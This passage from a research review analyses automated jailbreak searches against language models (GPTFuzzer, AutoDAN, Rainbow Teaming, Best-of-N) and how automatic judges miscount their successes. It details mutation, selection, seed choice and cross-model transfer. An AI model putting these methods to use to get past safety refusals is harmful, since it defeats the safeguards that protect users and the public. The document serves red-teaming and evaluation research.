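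In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template from a pool and has ChatGPT alter it in one of five ways: write a new template in the same style, merge it with another one, add text at the beginning, shorten it, or rephrase it. The new template inherits the scenario and wording of its parent. The program then inserts a question and sends the result to the target. A classifier, which Yu and colleagues trained on 7,700 replies they had labeled by hand, decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. The program adds the new template to the pool if it does and discards it otherwise.

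For a single question, fitness is therefore 1 or 0, and a near miss scores 0. But the search needs only the target's replies, so it can run directly against commercial models that AutoDAN could attack only with prompts it had evolved on other models.

The pool forms a family tree, with the handwritten templates at the top and each successful offspring below its parent. To choose the next parent, the program moves down the tree, at each step taking the branch with the highest value of

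*r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the program has chosen it, *N* is the number of choices the program has made at that point in the tree, and *c* is a constant. The first term favors templates that have done well (exploiting), and the second favors those the program has rarely tried (exploring).

Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 0.2. Template A has an average reward of 0.30 after 40 tries, and template B has 0.20 after 3 tries. A scores 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 and B scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the program chooses B despite its lower average. B's bonus shrinks as it is tried more, and the program returns to A unless B's offspring earn high rewards.

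Yu and colleagues added two rules to keep the descendants of one successful template from dominating the search. The program sometimes stops partway down the tree, so an older template can become a parent again. It also rewards successes far down the tree less than successes near the top.

### How much the starting templates matter

People had already written effective jailbreaks before the search began. Yu and colleagues collected 77 handwritten templates from the internet and tried each of them on 100 harmful questions. On Vicuna and ChatGPT, at least one template worked for every question, and the average number that worked per question was 57 on Vicuna and 22 on ChatGPT. On Llama-2-7B-chat, no template worked for 46 of the questions, and 47 of the templates failed on every question.

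The search then ran separately on each of those 46 questions, with a limit of 500 queries per question. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four sets of starting templates, or seeds.

| Starting templates | Questions broken, out of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 |
| All 77 | 43 | 178 |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

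None of the seeds had worked on any of these questions, so the five "most successful" seeds were those that had worked on the most *other* questions. Their offspring succeeded on the resistant questions far sooner than the offspring of poor seeds did. This is direct evidence that good parents tend to have good offspring, which evolutionary search depends on.

The average of 22 queries excludes those used to find the best seeds. Trying 77 templates on 100 questions takes 7,700 queries, or 167 for each of the 46 resistant questions. Including these raises the average to about 190 queries per question, slightly more than the search used with all 77 seeds. An attacker who wanted to break only these questions would have saved no queries by ranking the seeds first, though ranking would save queries over a longer list.

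This result also shows the effect of variation and inheritance over only a single generation. The run for each question stops at the first success, and the program discards every failure, so no new template can become a parent. Every template tested was a rewrite of a handwritten one or a merger of two. Without rewards to guide it, the tree search could only spread its tries among the handwritten seeds. The experiment shows that a model can resist a good template but still fail against one of a few dozen rewrites of it.

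Improvements can build up over generations in Yu and colleagues' other main test, where each template is tried on all 100 questions. Fitness is the share of questions a template works on, and any template that works on at least one joins the pool. Each template uses 100 queries, so the budget of 50,000 allows 500 templates. Starting from all 77 seeds, the search found a template that worked on 60% of the questions against Llama 2, compared with 20% for the best handwritten one. When the program chose parents at random, the best template worked on 37%.

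Seed quality mattered much less here than on single questions, where a poor start took 16 times as many queries. After 500 templates, the search that started from the 47 templates that had never worked did almost as well as the one that started from the five best seeds. Its best template worked on 53% of the questions, compared with 57% for the other search. For 93% of the questions, at least one of its five best templates worked, compared with 96%. This fits the idea that graded fitness lets a search improve weak templates, since a template that works on two questions can outrank one that works on only one. The larger number of tries may also have helped.

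A lack of variety in the seeds was harder to overcome. On Vicuna, only one of the handwritten templates had never worked, and when the search started from that one alone, its best template succeeded around 40% of the time. ChatGPT was harder to jailbreak by hand, but the search started there from three failed templates and produced one that worked on every question. With so few seeds the difference could be luck, but starting from a single seed does limit what crossover can combine.

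A later version of the work, *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), used a harder set of 100 questions that none of the 77 templates could get either Llama 2 or a newer GPT-3.5 to answer. A search therefore could not succeed on these questions by rediscovering templates that already worked.

GPTFuzzer was less successful against newer models. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) re-ran it on 200 harmful requests with a budget of 4,000 queries. It succeeded on all of them against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 58% against GPT-4 Turbo and 28% against GPT-4o. An improved version of the method succeeded on 98% against GPT-4o with the same budget. GPTFuzzer's low figure on that model therefore reflected the design of its search at least as much as the strength of the safeguard.

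### Rainbow Teaming

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer try to get a model to answer a given request. Rainbow Teaming also searches for requests that the model will answer, because Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a map of the model's weaknesses. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play or slang. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

In each round the program takes a prompt from one cell and picks another cell as the destination for its offspring. For example, the parent might be a role-play prompt about planning a crime, and the destination the cell for fraud and misspellings. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites the prompt once to fit the new category and again to fit the new style, and the offspring inherits whatever the rewrites leave unchanged. The program drops offspring that are too similar to their parents, about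 24% of the total, because otherwise nearly identical prompts would fill the grid.

A judge, also a Llama 2 model, then compares the target's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the prompt already in the destination cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply occupies the cell. Fitness therefore depends on comparisons within one cell, so a mediocre prompt can survive for a long time in a difficult cell. The program also directs more offspring to cells whose prompts score poorly on a separate safety classifier.

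Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches it, no offspring can score higher and selection stops. A judge that compares two replies can still pick the more harmful one, so the prompts in the archive keep changing even after nearly all of them succeed.

The search runs for 2,000 iterations, whether or not the prompts already succeed. Each iteration processes at least 16 prompts, so a full run produces at least 32,000 candidates for 100 cells. The run took about two days on a cluster of A100s.

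Unlike the other two searches, Rainbow Teaming can start without handwritten jailbreaks. A language model writes the first prompts from the list of risk categories. The search still relies on human knowledge at the mutation step, where example prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues wrote for each attack style show the model how to change a prompt.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The figure was 98% for Vicuna and Mistral 7B. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 resisted the prompts no better than the smallest one, with at least 90% succeeding.

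These rates are high partly because the search was free to choose its requests. Samvelyan and colleagues also gave the search 100 specific harmful behaviors from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. It produced 1,000 prompts, and the target had four chances to reply to each. According to the benchmark's classifier, eight prompts succeeded, covering seven of the 100 behaviors. According to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, 66 prompts succeeded, covering 41 behaviors. These results differ widely, but both are far below 92%. The archive is more useful to a developer checking whether a model has weaknesses across all the main categories of harm, while the benchmark results are more useful to an attacker with one particular aim.

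Rainbow Teaming held up better than AutoDAN against a safety system prompt. Meta originally supplied one with Llama 2 but withdrew it because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. When that prompt was used, Rainbow Teaming's share of successful prompts fell from 92% to 51% as scored by GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% as scored by Llama Guard. Unlike AutoDAN, Rainbow Teaming can fill a cell with any request from a broad category, so if the model refuses one request however it is worded, the search can use another. The two papers may also have used different system prompts, so the comparison is rough.

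In RainbowPlus, a successor, Dang and colleagues keep many prompts in each cell and score them separately. This produced about 10,400 distinct prompts against one small Mistral model, compared with 100 for the original method. They also re-ran Rainbow Teaming on newer models, using a much smaller model to write the mutations and half as many iterations. Depending on the starting data, 36% to 47% of its prompts succeeded on Llama 3.1 and 3% to 14% on Google's Gemma 2. The original 92% success rate therefore probably depended partly on a capable mutator and a long run, as well as on weak targets.

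### Prompts on models they did not evolve on

All three teams tried their evolved prompts on other models. Of the prompts that AutoDAN evolved on Llama 2, 73% worked on Vicuna and 73% on Guanaco. Only 6% of the prompts evolved on either of those weaker models worked on Llama 2.

Most of the gap between 73% and 6% in AutoDAN's results exists because Llama 2 was harder to jailbreak, not because evolving on it produced better prompts. Prompts from Guanaco worked on Vicuna 74% of the time, and prompts from Vicuna worked on Guanaco 71% of the time, so evolving on Llama 2 gave no advantage on the weaker models.

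Separating the two effects requires holding the receiving model fixed and varying the model on which the prompts evolved. Samvelyan and colleagues' results allow this for five receiving models. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded in at least one of four replies, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Prompts evolved on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
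| Llama 2 | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral | 0.7 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

Here success depended on which model the prompts came from. Prompts from Llama 3 succeeded five times as often on GPT-4o, and about 50 times as often on Llama 2, as prompts from Mistral. But on Mistral, prompts from Vicuna did better than prompts from either Llama model. This may be because Vicuna and Mistral comply with the same blunt requests. Common ancestry doesn't explain it, since they don't share a base model.

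The model that prompts evolved against mattered for Rainbow Teaming but hardly at all for AutoDAN. One likely reason is that AutoDAN's prompts all descend from the same handwritten jailbreak, so they have a lot in common whichever model they evolved against. Another is that AutoDAN stops as soon as the target complies, which leaves little time for prompts to specialize. Rainbow Teaming starts without handwritten jailbreaks and continues for thousands of rounds. Mistral complied with nearly everything, so most rounds against it would have selected for more harmful replies and very few for getting past a refusal. The resulting prompts would be of little use against Llama 2, which refuses more.

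Biologists call this local adaptation. A prompt's ability to get past a strong refusal doesn't affect its fitness on a weak model, so selection neither preserves nor improves that ability.

Evolving prompts on a weaker model first looks like a poor remedy for an attacker who faces a plateau. AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompt succeeded on 2.3% of requests against Llama 2. Evolving it on Vicuna or Guanaco raised its success rate against Llama 2 to 6%, while evolving it on Llama 2 raised the rate to 61%. Working on a weaker model might still produce useful seeds, since GPTFuzzer had considerable success starting from templates that had never worked.

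How well prompts developed on one model work on a commercial model also depends heavily on the commercial model. The prompts AutoDAN developed on Llama 2 worked on 66% of requests against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and those it developed on Vicuna worked on 71%. Against GPT-4, the Llama 2 prompts worked on less than 1%. But two-thirds of the prompts Rainbow Teaming developed on Llama 3 worked on the later GPT-4o, though that search also chose the requests.

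A search can counter local adaptation by selecting on several models at once. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna together for 80,000 queries and added a template to the pool only if it succeeded on all three. They tried the five best templates on 100 new questions and on models the search had not queried. At least one of the five worked on more than 90% of the questions against Claude 2, about 80% against the largest Llama 2 model and more than 60% against GPT-4. Handwritten templates and other automated attacks did worse. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare these templates with ones evolved on a single model, so it is unclear how much selecting on three models contributed to these results.

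Replacing or retraining a model changes the environment the prompts adapted to, so some of them stop working, though the loss may be brief. Yu and colleagues describe a handwritten template that worked on an older version of GPT-3.5 but failed after OpenAI updated the model. Adding some text to the beginning made it work on both versions.

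## Whether selection does the work or only the number of tries

AutoDAN jailbroke Llama 2 on 61% of requests, compared with 2.3% for the handwritten prompt it started from. Part of that gain came from extra tries, since the handwritten prompt had one try per request and the search had up to 100 rounds of tries. Another part came from the human work in the starting material.

### Trying again without inheritance

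In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how often an attacker succeeds when no try builds on an earlier one. Their program takes a harmful request, randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters a few characters, then sends the result to the target model. If the model refuses, the program returns to the original request and makes new random changes. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers reviewed by hand every reply it flagged as harmful. They tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 tries for each. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one try drew a harmful reply.

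| Tries per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 42 | 8 |
| 100 | 41 | 49 | 11 |
| 500 | 57 | 66 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 74 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 78 | 89 | 50 |

A single plain request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini. On Sonnet, 500 blind tries therefore raised the success rate about as much as AutoDAN did on Llama 2. The models, requests and judges all differ, so the comparison is rough, but a rise of that size doesn't require evolution.

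Repeated tries succeed far more often when the request varies. At 500 tries, garbled requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as plain repetition on two of the three models and 22 times as often on the third. When Hughes and colleagues turned the models' sampling randomness down to zero, repeating the same request achieved almost nothing except on Gemini Pro. Garbled requests still worked, though their success rates fell by between 1 and 28 percentage points.

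The method also worked on other models when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-ran it in *Depth, Not Breadth*. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 89%, 92% and 62% of requests on three small open models. They also found a mistake in their own setup that could affect other studies. One of their attacks sent the same prompt every time to a model with its randomness turned off, so its 100 tries tested no more than one would have.

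### Whether offspring resemble their parents

How much evolution gains over blind variation depends on how far offspring resemble their parents. Animal breeders use a simple equation for this:

*m*′ = *m* + *h*(*s* − *m*)

Here *m* is the population's average chance of success, *s* is the average among the chosen parents, *h* is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep, and *m*′ is the offspring's average.

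Suppose 95% of wordings work 2% of the time and the other 5% work 40% of the time, so the average success rate *m* is 3.9%. The better wordings produce about half of all successes, and a wording that has succeeded once has an average chance *s* of about 21% of succeeding again. If offspring keep half of that advantage over *m*, the next generation averages 13%. If they keep none, it averages 3.9%, and the search does no better than Best-of-N.

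The gap between *s* and *m* seems to be large in practice. Hughes and colleagues re-sent their successful prompts 100 times each, and the prompts worked again between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. The 46% was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 100 fresh tries had failed on most requests, so some wordings are much better than others. But a single success is partly luck, even for prompts from a more deliberate search. In *AutoRISE* (2026), which uses an AI agent to evolve attack strategies, successful prompts worked again only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

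For random garbling, *h* looks low, because even small mutations removed much of a parent's success rate. Hughes and colleagues also attacked models that accept speech, by changing a recording's speed, pitch and background noise. A successful recording worked again 14.6% of the time. When they applied the same changes a second time, the new file sounded identical but had a slightly different waveform, and the rate fell by a third, to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" cut the original rate by five-sixths, to 2.5%.

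Hughes and colleagues tried CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, on these recordings and found no upward trend in the success rate, a result they call preliminary. CMA-ES draws candidates from a probability distribution and keeps shifting the distribution toward the best scorers. They also tried a simpler search, which kept the best sound change and then added another on top. It improved for about 12 steps on the requests it was tuned on but not on new ones. In both searches, they were looking for one alteration that would work on many requests, which is harder than finding one that works on a single request.

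Biroli's fitted model allows a rough estimate of the most that selection could add when the variation is random noise. In that model, the best possible variant of a request beats the average variant by a factor of

1 + 1/*r*

where *r* is a fitted number that is small when a few variants do much better than the rest. At the typical fitted values, the factor is about 1.4 for Gemma 2 and 9 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Even an attacker who could always pick the best variant would save less than a third of the tries on Gemma, though nearly nine-tenths on Qwen. Biroli made most of these variants by adding noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, so the limits don't apply to rewrites that change what a prompt says.

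Meaningful text is probably more heritable. In GPTFuzzer, the offspring of the best handwritten templates succeeded far sooner than the offspring of poor ones. Hughes and colleagues found something similar when they placed a text that already weakened refusals in front of each garbled request. Plain Best-of-N needed 6,000 tries to reach a given success rate. With the added text, it needed 71 to 353 tries, depending on the model, which is 17 to 85 times fewer.

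The researchers had found most of these texts by having GPT-4o revise earlier attempts based on their scores. This didn't work on Claude, so for that model they assembled the text from replies that earlier Best-of-N runs had obtained. In both cases, new tries built on earlier successes. However, the count leaves out the tries needed to find the text, so only an attacker with many requests gets the full saving.

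### What happens when the founding searches lose a part

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a method and measure how much worse it performs. Yu and colleagues did this with GPTFuzzer's rule for choosing parent templates. Each version tried about 500 new templates on Llama 2, using the same 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 2 answered.

| How the program chose parents | Best template | At least one of the best five |
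|---|---|---|
| At random | 37 | 55 |
| Each template in turn | 29 | 59 |
| Bandit rule | 55 | 81 |
| Tree search | 60 | 87 |

The bandit rule applies the tree search's scoring formula to the whole pool and ignores ancestry. Choosing parents by their record made a large difference, and nearly all of the gain came with the bandit rule. The gap between random choice and taking turns could easily be chance, because their order reverses in the last column.

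This is the best evidence for selection among the founding experiments, because the number of queries was the same in every row. But the random version still involves some selection, because a new template that fails on every question never joins the pool and so leaves no descendants. Of the 77 handwritten templates, 30 had worked at least once, so the first random draw has a 39% chance of picking one that has worked. Once 200 successful offspring have joined the pool, that chance is 83%.

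The best handwritten template worked on 20% of the questions, so the full search gained 40 percentage points. About 23 of those points depended on choosing parents by their record. The other 17 came from weak selection of which templates entered the pool and from picking the best of 500 templates, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

The way the program made new templates mattered about as much. Yu and colleagues kept the tree search but allowed only one kind of rewrite at a time. The best template worked on 47% of questions when the program could only merge two templates, 32% when it could only rephrase them and 23% when it could only shorten them. The last result was barely better than that of the handwritten templates, even with full selection.

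Yu and colleagues also compared GPTFuzzer with a method called Masterkey, in which ChatGPT rewrote the best handwritten template five times without learning whether any rewrite had worked. On the Llama 2 family, the five rewrites together succeeded on fewer than 20% of questions. They attribute this to the lack of feedback and of variety in the rewriting. But GPTFuzzer's five templates were the best of roughly 270 in that experiment, so it had about 50 times as many chances, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

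Rainbow Teaming's standard method draws parents at random, so selection happens only in the contest for each cell. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that ignored earlier prompts and wrote every candidate from scratch, and the full method stayed ahead of it on Llama 2. They show this result only as a curve, but they give figures for a harmless version of the task, in which the program searched for trivia questions that a small model would get wrong. Average fitness was 0.91 when new questions built on old ones and 0.79 when they didn't.

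Starting from scratch therefore achieved most of what the full search did. It also removes accumulated rewrites along with selection, and a prompt rewritten a dozen times may be better than a fresh one simply because it has changed more.

Another version kept both inheritance and selection but confined offspring to their parent's cell, which produced 100 separate lineages. It too did worse than the full method. Part of Rainbow Teaming's strength therefore comes from taking a trick that works for one category of request and trying it on another.

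### How much of AutoDAN is human work

Liu and colleagues added AutoDAN's components one at a time. A plain genetic algorithm that started from a simple instruction to answer every question succeeded on 27% of requests to Llama 2. Starting from the handwritten jailbreak instead raised this to 42%, adding a language model to rewrite prompts raised it to 56%, and adding the two-level search over sentences and words raised it to 61%.

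The handwritten jailbreak was almost useless alone, but starting the population from it added 14 points. The language model added about as much, probably mainly by writing the first generation of variants, since it rewrites only 1% of offspring. In a separate test on 100 requests, the search succeeded on 51% when a language model wrote the first generation and 33% when a program made it by swapping synonyms. So most of the improvement over the plain algorithm came from better starting material, and only 5 points came from a better search.

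The 27% is harder to interpret because all four versions make many tries and select among them, and Liu and colleagues didn't test one that makes as many tries without selecting. Most later ablations have the same gap. For example, *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) compares crossover alone, mutation alone and the two together, with the same number of offspring in each. It finds that the combination improves fastest, but every version keeps the best prompts.

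*ForgeDAN* (2025) reports two other ablations that come closer to testing selection. Its genetic attack scores prompts by the meaning of the replies. With mutation limited to swapping synonyms, the attack still succeeded on 56% to 98% of requests, depending on the model. When AutoDAN's fitness score replaced its own, the attack stopped working. If only the number of tries mattered, changing the score should have made little difference. But a misleading score can do worse than no score because it favors the wrong prompts, so this result doesn't show how random selection would have fared.

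*Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that an evolutionary attack on OpenAI's o1-mini performed only modestly worse when it was cut from many generations to one. Removing the initial rewrite of the request reduced performance much more. In that attack, good starting material apparently mattered more than many generations.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Published comparisons between kinds of search often involve very different budgets. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search tested a median of 720 candidates per request, while a search in which a language model revised its own prompt after each reply tested 24. The paper therefore treats budget as the first explanation wherever the smaller search does worse.

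With the same number of tries, an attack that uses feedback can do worse than one that doesn't. *Red-TTT* (2026) compares independent sampling with two well-known attacks, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after reading the target's reply, and TAP explores a tree of such revisions. Both did worse than sampling the same number of independent prompts and keeping any that worked. One possible reason is that revisions stay close to a first idea that could not have worked, while independent samples vary more. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) similarly accepts a lower success rate per prompt in order to generate many prompts in parallel with the same amount of compute.

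*Red-TTT* also tests an attacker that does learn from its successes. After each round, the method updates the attacker model's weights to favor what scored well, so later prompts come from a changed model rather than from edits to earlier prompts. With 120 queries per request, this attacker succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the requests that an unchanging attacker had failed on with the same number of queries. A second run of the unchanging attacker would presumably have succeeded on some of these too. But on one set of hard requests, against Llama 3, the unchanging attacker's success rate leveled off as the number of queries grew, while the learning attacker kept finding new successes. A second judge, which the attacker had never trained against, ranked the methods in the same order.

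This suggests that selection matters most on requests that blind tries fail to break. Both methods break easy requests within a few dozen tries, so an average over all requests hides much of the difference between the methods.

Two searches that make the same number of queries may still differ in cost. In an evolutionary search, the language model's input before each rewrite has to include the parents and their results, and that text costs money. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues this for programming and similar tasks, and repeats the comparison between evolution and independent sampling at equal token cost. It also re-runs the winning programs, and one apparent fivefold advantage disappears because the programs had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

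Outside security, the gain from evolution can be small even when evolution uses more tries. *OptAgent* (2025) uses evolution to improve the wording of online shopping searches. Replacing evolution with the best of five independent rewrites lowered its score by 6.4%.

### The missing experiment

At equal numbers of queries, the effect of selection has ranged from a slight drop in attack success, with PAIR and TAP, to a rise from 37% to 60% in GPTFuzzer. The GPTFuzzer result may understate the effect, since its random version still selected a little. But the gain is small compared with that from more tries, which raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from under 1% to 57%. An attacker with a weak starting prompt and a few hundred queries would probably gain more from a better prompt than from a better selection rule.

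A cleaner estimate needs three searches with the same target, starting templates, rewriting model, judge and number of queries. The first would rewrite only the original templates. The second would also rewrite its own rewrites, but choose at random which ones to keep and copy. The third would do the same, but keep and copy the ones that scored best. The difference in results between the first and second would measure the value of accumulated changes, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of selection alone. Each search's best prompts would also need to be retested on new replies, because their high scores would be partly due to luck.

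Rainbow Teaming's from-scratch version is close to the restarting search, and GPTFuzzer's random version falls between drifting and selecting. None of the founding papers reports a true drifting search. This gap matters for agent lineages, because a safeguard drifts when rewriting changes an agent's prompt and no test depends on the safeguard. If drifting prompts got past refusals nearly as often as selected ones, the danger to a lineage would come mainly from rewriting, and removing the pressure to break rules would do little to reduce it.

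## How success is scored and how scoring errors distort the results

A jailbreak search can produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so a program usually decides which ones count as successes. The program's mistakes affect both which prompts survive and the success rate researchers report.

### Kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computation is a list of refusal phrases, like the one AutoDAN uses to determine when to stop. Replies can also be judged by a classifier trained on human-labeled replies or by a general language model given a written rubric. Researchers check all of these against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. In a sample of 100 replies, Samvelyan and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81%.

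Some replies are hard to classify because the model plays along without giving the forbidden content (partial refusal) or gives the content with a warning (partial compliance). Yu and colleagues count only partial or full compliance as a jailbreak. They compared five automatic judges with their own labels on 1,540 replies from ChatGPT. In the table, the hit rate is the percentage of real jailbreaks the judge flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of failed attempts it flagged.

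| Judge | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 71 | 34 | 8.8 | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 68 | 13 | 3.3 | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 88 | 88 | 12.3 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 92 | 8.2 | 87 minutes |
| Trained classifier | 96 | 94 | 2.7 | 37 seconds |

An accuracy of 71% is only slightly better than a judge would get by calling every attempt a failure. The figures imply that about 35% of the replies were real jailbreaks, so such a judge would have scored 65%.

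The trained classifier did best, and GPTFuzzer uses it. But Yu and colleagues had trained it on other ChatGPT replies to the same 77 handwritten templates. The search then applied it to new templates and other target models, where its error rates could be quite different.

### When real successes are rare

Even if the error rates stay the same, the classifier's flags become much less reliable when few attempts succeed. Suppose a search tries 10,000 candidates against a strong safeguard and 1% of them work. The classifier flags 94 of the 100 real successes and 2.7% of the 9,900 failures, which is 267. Only 94 of the 361 reported successes, or 26%, are real. In the original test, where 35% of replies were jailbreaks, about 95% of the classifier's flags would have been correct.

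Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true success rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the expected reported rate is

*h*α + *f*(1 − α)

In the example this comes to 3.6%, and it would have been 2.7% even if nothing had worked. Researchers can solve the equation for α only if they know the judge's error rates on the replies in question, and these rates can differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each comply half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports 60% for one model, where most of its errors are false positives, and 46% for the other, where most are false negatives.

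Repeated tries add false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 2.7% and errors are independent, a model that never complies still has a 75% chance of at least one reported jailbreak in 50 tries. The real figure is probably lower, since a judge that scores one flat refusal correctly will usually do the same with the next.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem when they ran Best-of-N with an automatic judge. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. This correction underrates an attack that gets several flagged replies to the same request. If each flag has a 26% chance of being right, five independent flags give a 78% chance that at least one is. Schwinn and colleagues therefore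 recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The Best-of-N results in the previous section are more reliable because the researchers read every flagged reply.

### How selection spreads a judge's mistakes

In evolutionary search, new prompts can also inherit the features that caused the judge to misclassify earlier ones. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 candidates work and another 300 are decoys, which draw harmless replies that the judge flags 90% of the time. If the judge flags none of the other 9,600, its overall false-alarm rate is still 2.7%, and about 26% of the flagged candidates work.

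If the search then copies only flagged candidates, and offspring behave like their parents, 26% of candidates in the next generation work and 74% are decoys. The true success rate rises from 1% to 26%, but the reported rate rises from 3.6% to 91%. The judge's false-alarm rate rises from 2.7% to 90%, even though the judge has not changed. Further generations barely raise the true success rate, because the judge flags decoys almost as often as real jailbreaks.

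In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an automated search found a way to raise its score without testing the defense. The search used reinforcement learning, and its score measured how likely the target was to produce a chosen phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

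Schwinn and colleagues measured how well judges perform on replies that have already passed one judge. They obtained human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, then tested four other judges on a balanced subset. On average, the four judges did little better than chance. The first judge had already removed the easy refusals, so this result doesn't mean the judges are useless in general, but a search bases its selection on the kind of replies that remained.

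One of the attacks in that study used a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts. On a Llama model, one of the four judges ranked a harmful reply from this attack above a harmless one only 48% of the time, compared with 64% for a version of the attack without a judge. This fits the idea that optimizing against a judge produces replies that are harder for judges to classify. The study didn't test evolutionary search over whole prompts, so the size of the effect in AutoDAN or GPTFuzzer is unknown.

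### The same replies under different judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had labeled. The results imply that people labeled about 45% of the replies harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 53% and three small language models flagged 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao didn't tune the language models' instructions, so better instructions might narrow the gap. The language models' verdicts also depended too much on tone. Adding one sentence of refusal to the start of a harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, but fewer than 1% of the classifier's.

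Two judges can disagree about which replies are harmful as well as how many. Biroli scored the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model twice. One judge flagged 4.4% of them, the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%, and both flagged only 0.12%. The first judge therefore didn't flag over half of the replies that HarmBench did. The choice of judge mattered less for the share of requests that ever succeeded. With 30,000 replies to each of 400 requests, all but 23 requests got at least one reply that both judges flagged. However, with that many replies, both judges could have wrongly flagged a few of the same ones.

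Rainbow Teaming's results on specific harmful behaviors varied about as widely, with eight successful prompts according to one classifier and 66 according to another. But it did better on both classifiers than PAIR, the attack in which a model revises its own prompt. When PAIR used the same model to write its prompts, it had one success according to the first classifier and 14 according to the second. The ranking of two attacks may therefore be more reliable than either success rate.

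Samvelyan and colleagues also used their method to find prompts that get models to help with cyberattacks. An automatic benchmark scored 100% of the prompts as successful against all four target models, while human experts judged between 80% and 94% successful, depending on the model. The experts found that more than 90% of the prompts worked on the two smaller models, compared with 80% on the two larger ones, a difference the automatic score did not show.

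Some automatic judges undercount successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* combined three automatic evaluators and compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The combined evaluators wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks but missed 24% of the real ones. They missed 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, so comparing their results between those fields would be misleading. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one person read 618 replies, most of them cases on which the automatic grader had been inconsistent or undecided. The grader had counted 402 of them as successful attacks, while the person counted 494. Using the person's labels raised the genetic search's measured success rate by up to six percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

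*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports that even two recent judges differ by about 30% in the success rates they give for the same two models. Readers therefore can't discount published rates by a standard amount without knowing which judge produced them.

### The best of many noisy scores

Even with a perfect judge, scores would depend partly on luck. Suppose a search produces 500 templates that each work on 40% of all possible questions, and tests each template on a separate random sample of 100. Chance typically moves a score by about five percentage points, and the best of the 500 will score about 55%. On new questions, that template would average 40% again. Choosing the highest score favors templates that got lucky, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

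GPTFuzzer's best template for Llama 2 worked on 60% of the questions, but the search chose it for its score on those same questions. This inflates the score, though probably by less than the 15 points in the example, because real templates differ in quality. Choosing parents at random reached 37%. The inflation affects the comparison between the two figures less, because the 37% is also the best of about 500.

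Testing the winning template on new requests removes this kind of luck. Yu and colleagues tested the templates they had evolved on three models together with 100 new questions. But this doesn't correct the judge's errors. A template that draws rambling, harmless replies that the judge mistakes for compliance will probably do the same on new questions.

That requires a second judge that had no part in the selection. In the example with 10,000 candidates, suppose a second judge has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. The two judges would agree on 88 of the real successes and wrongly agree on about seven of the failures, so 92% of the candidates flagged by both would be real successes, up from 26% with the first judge alone.

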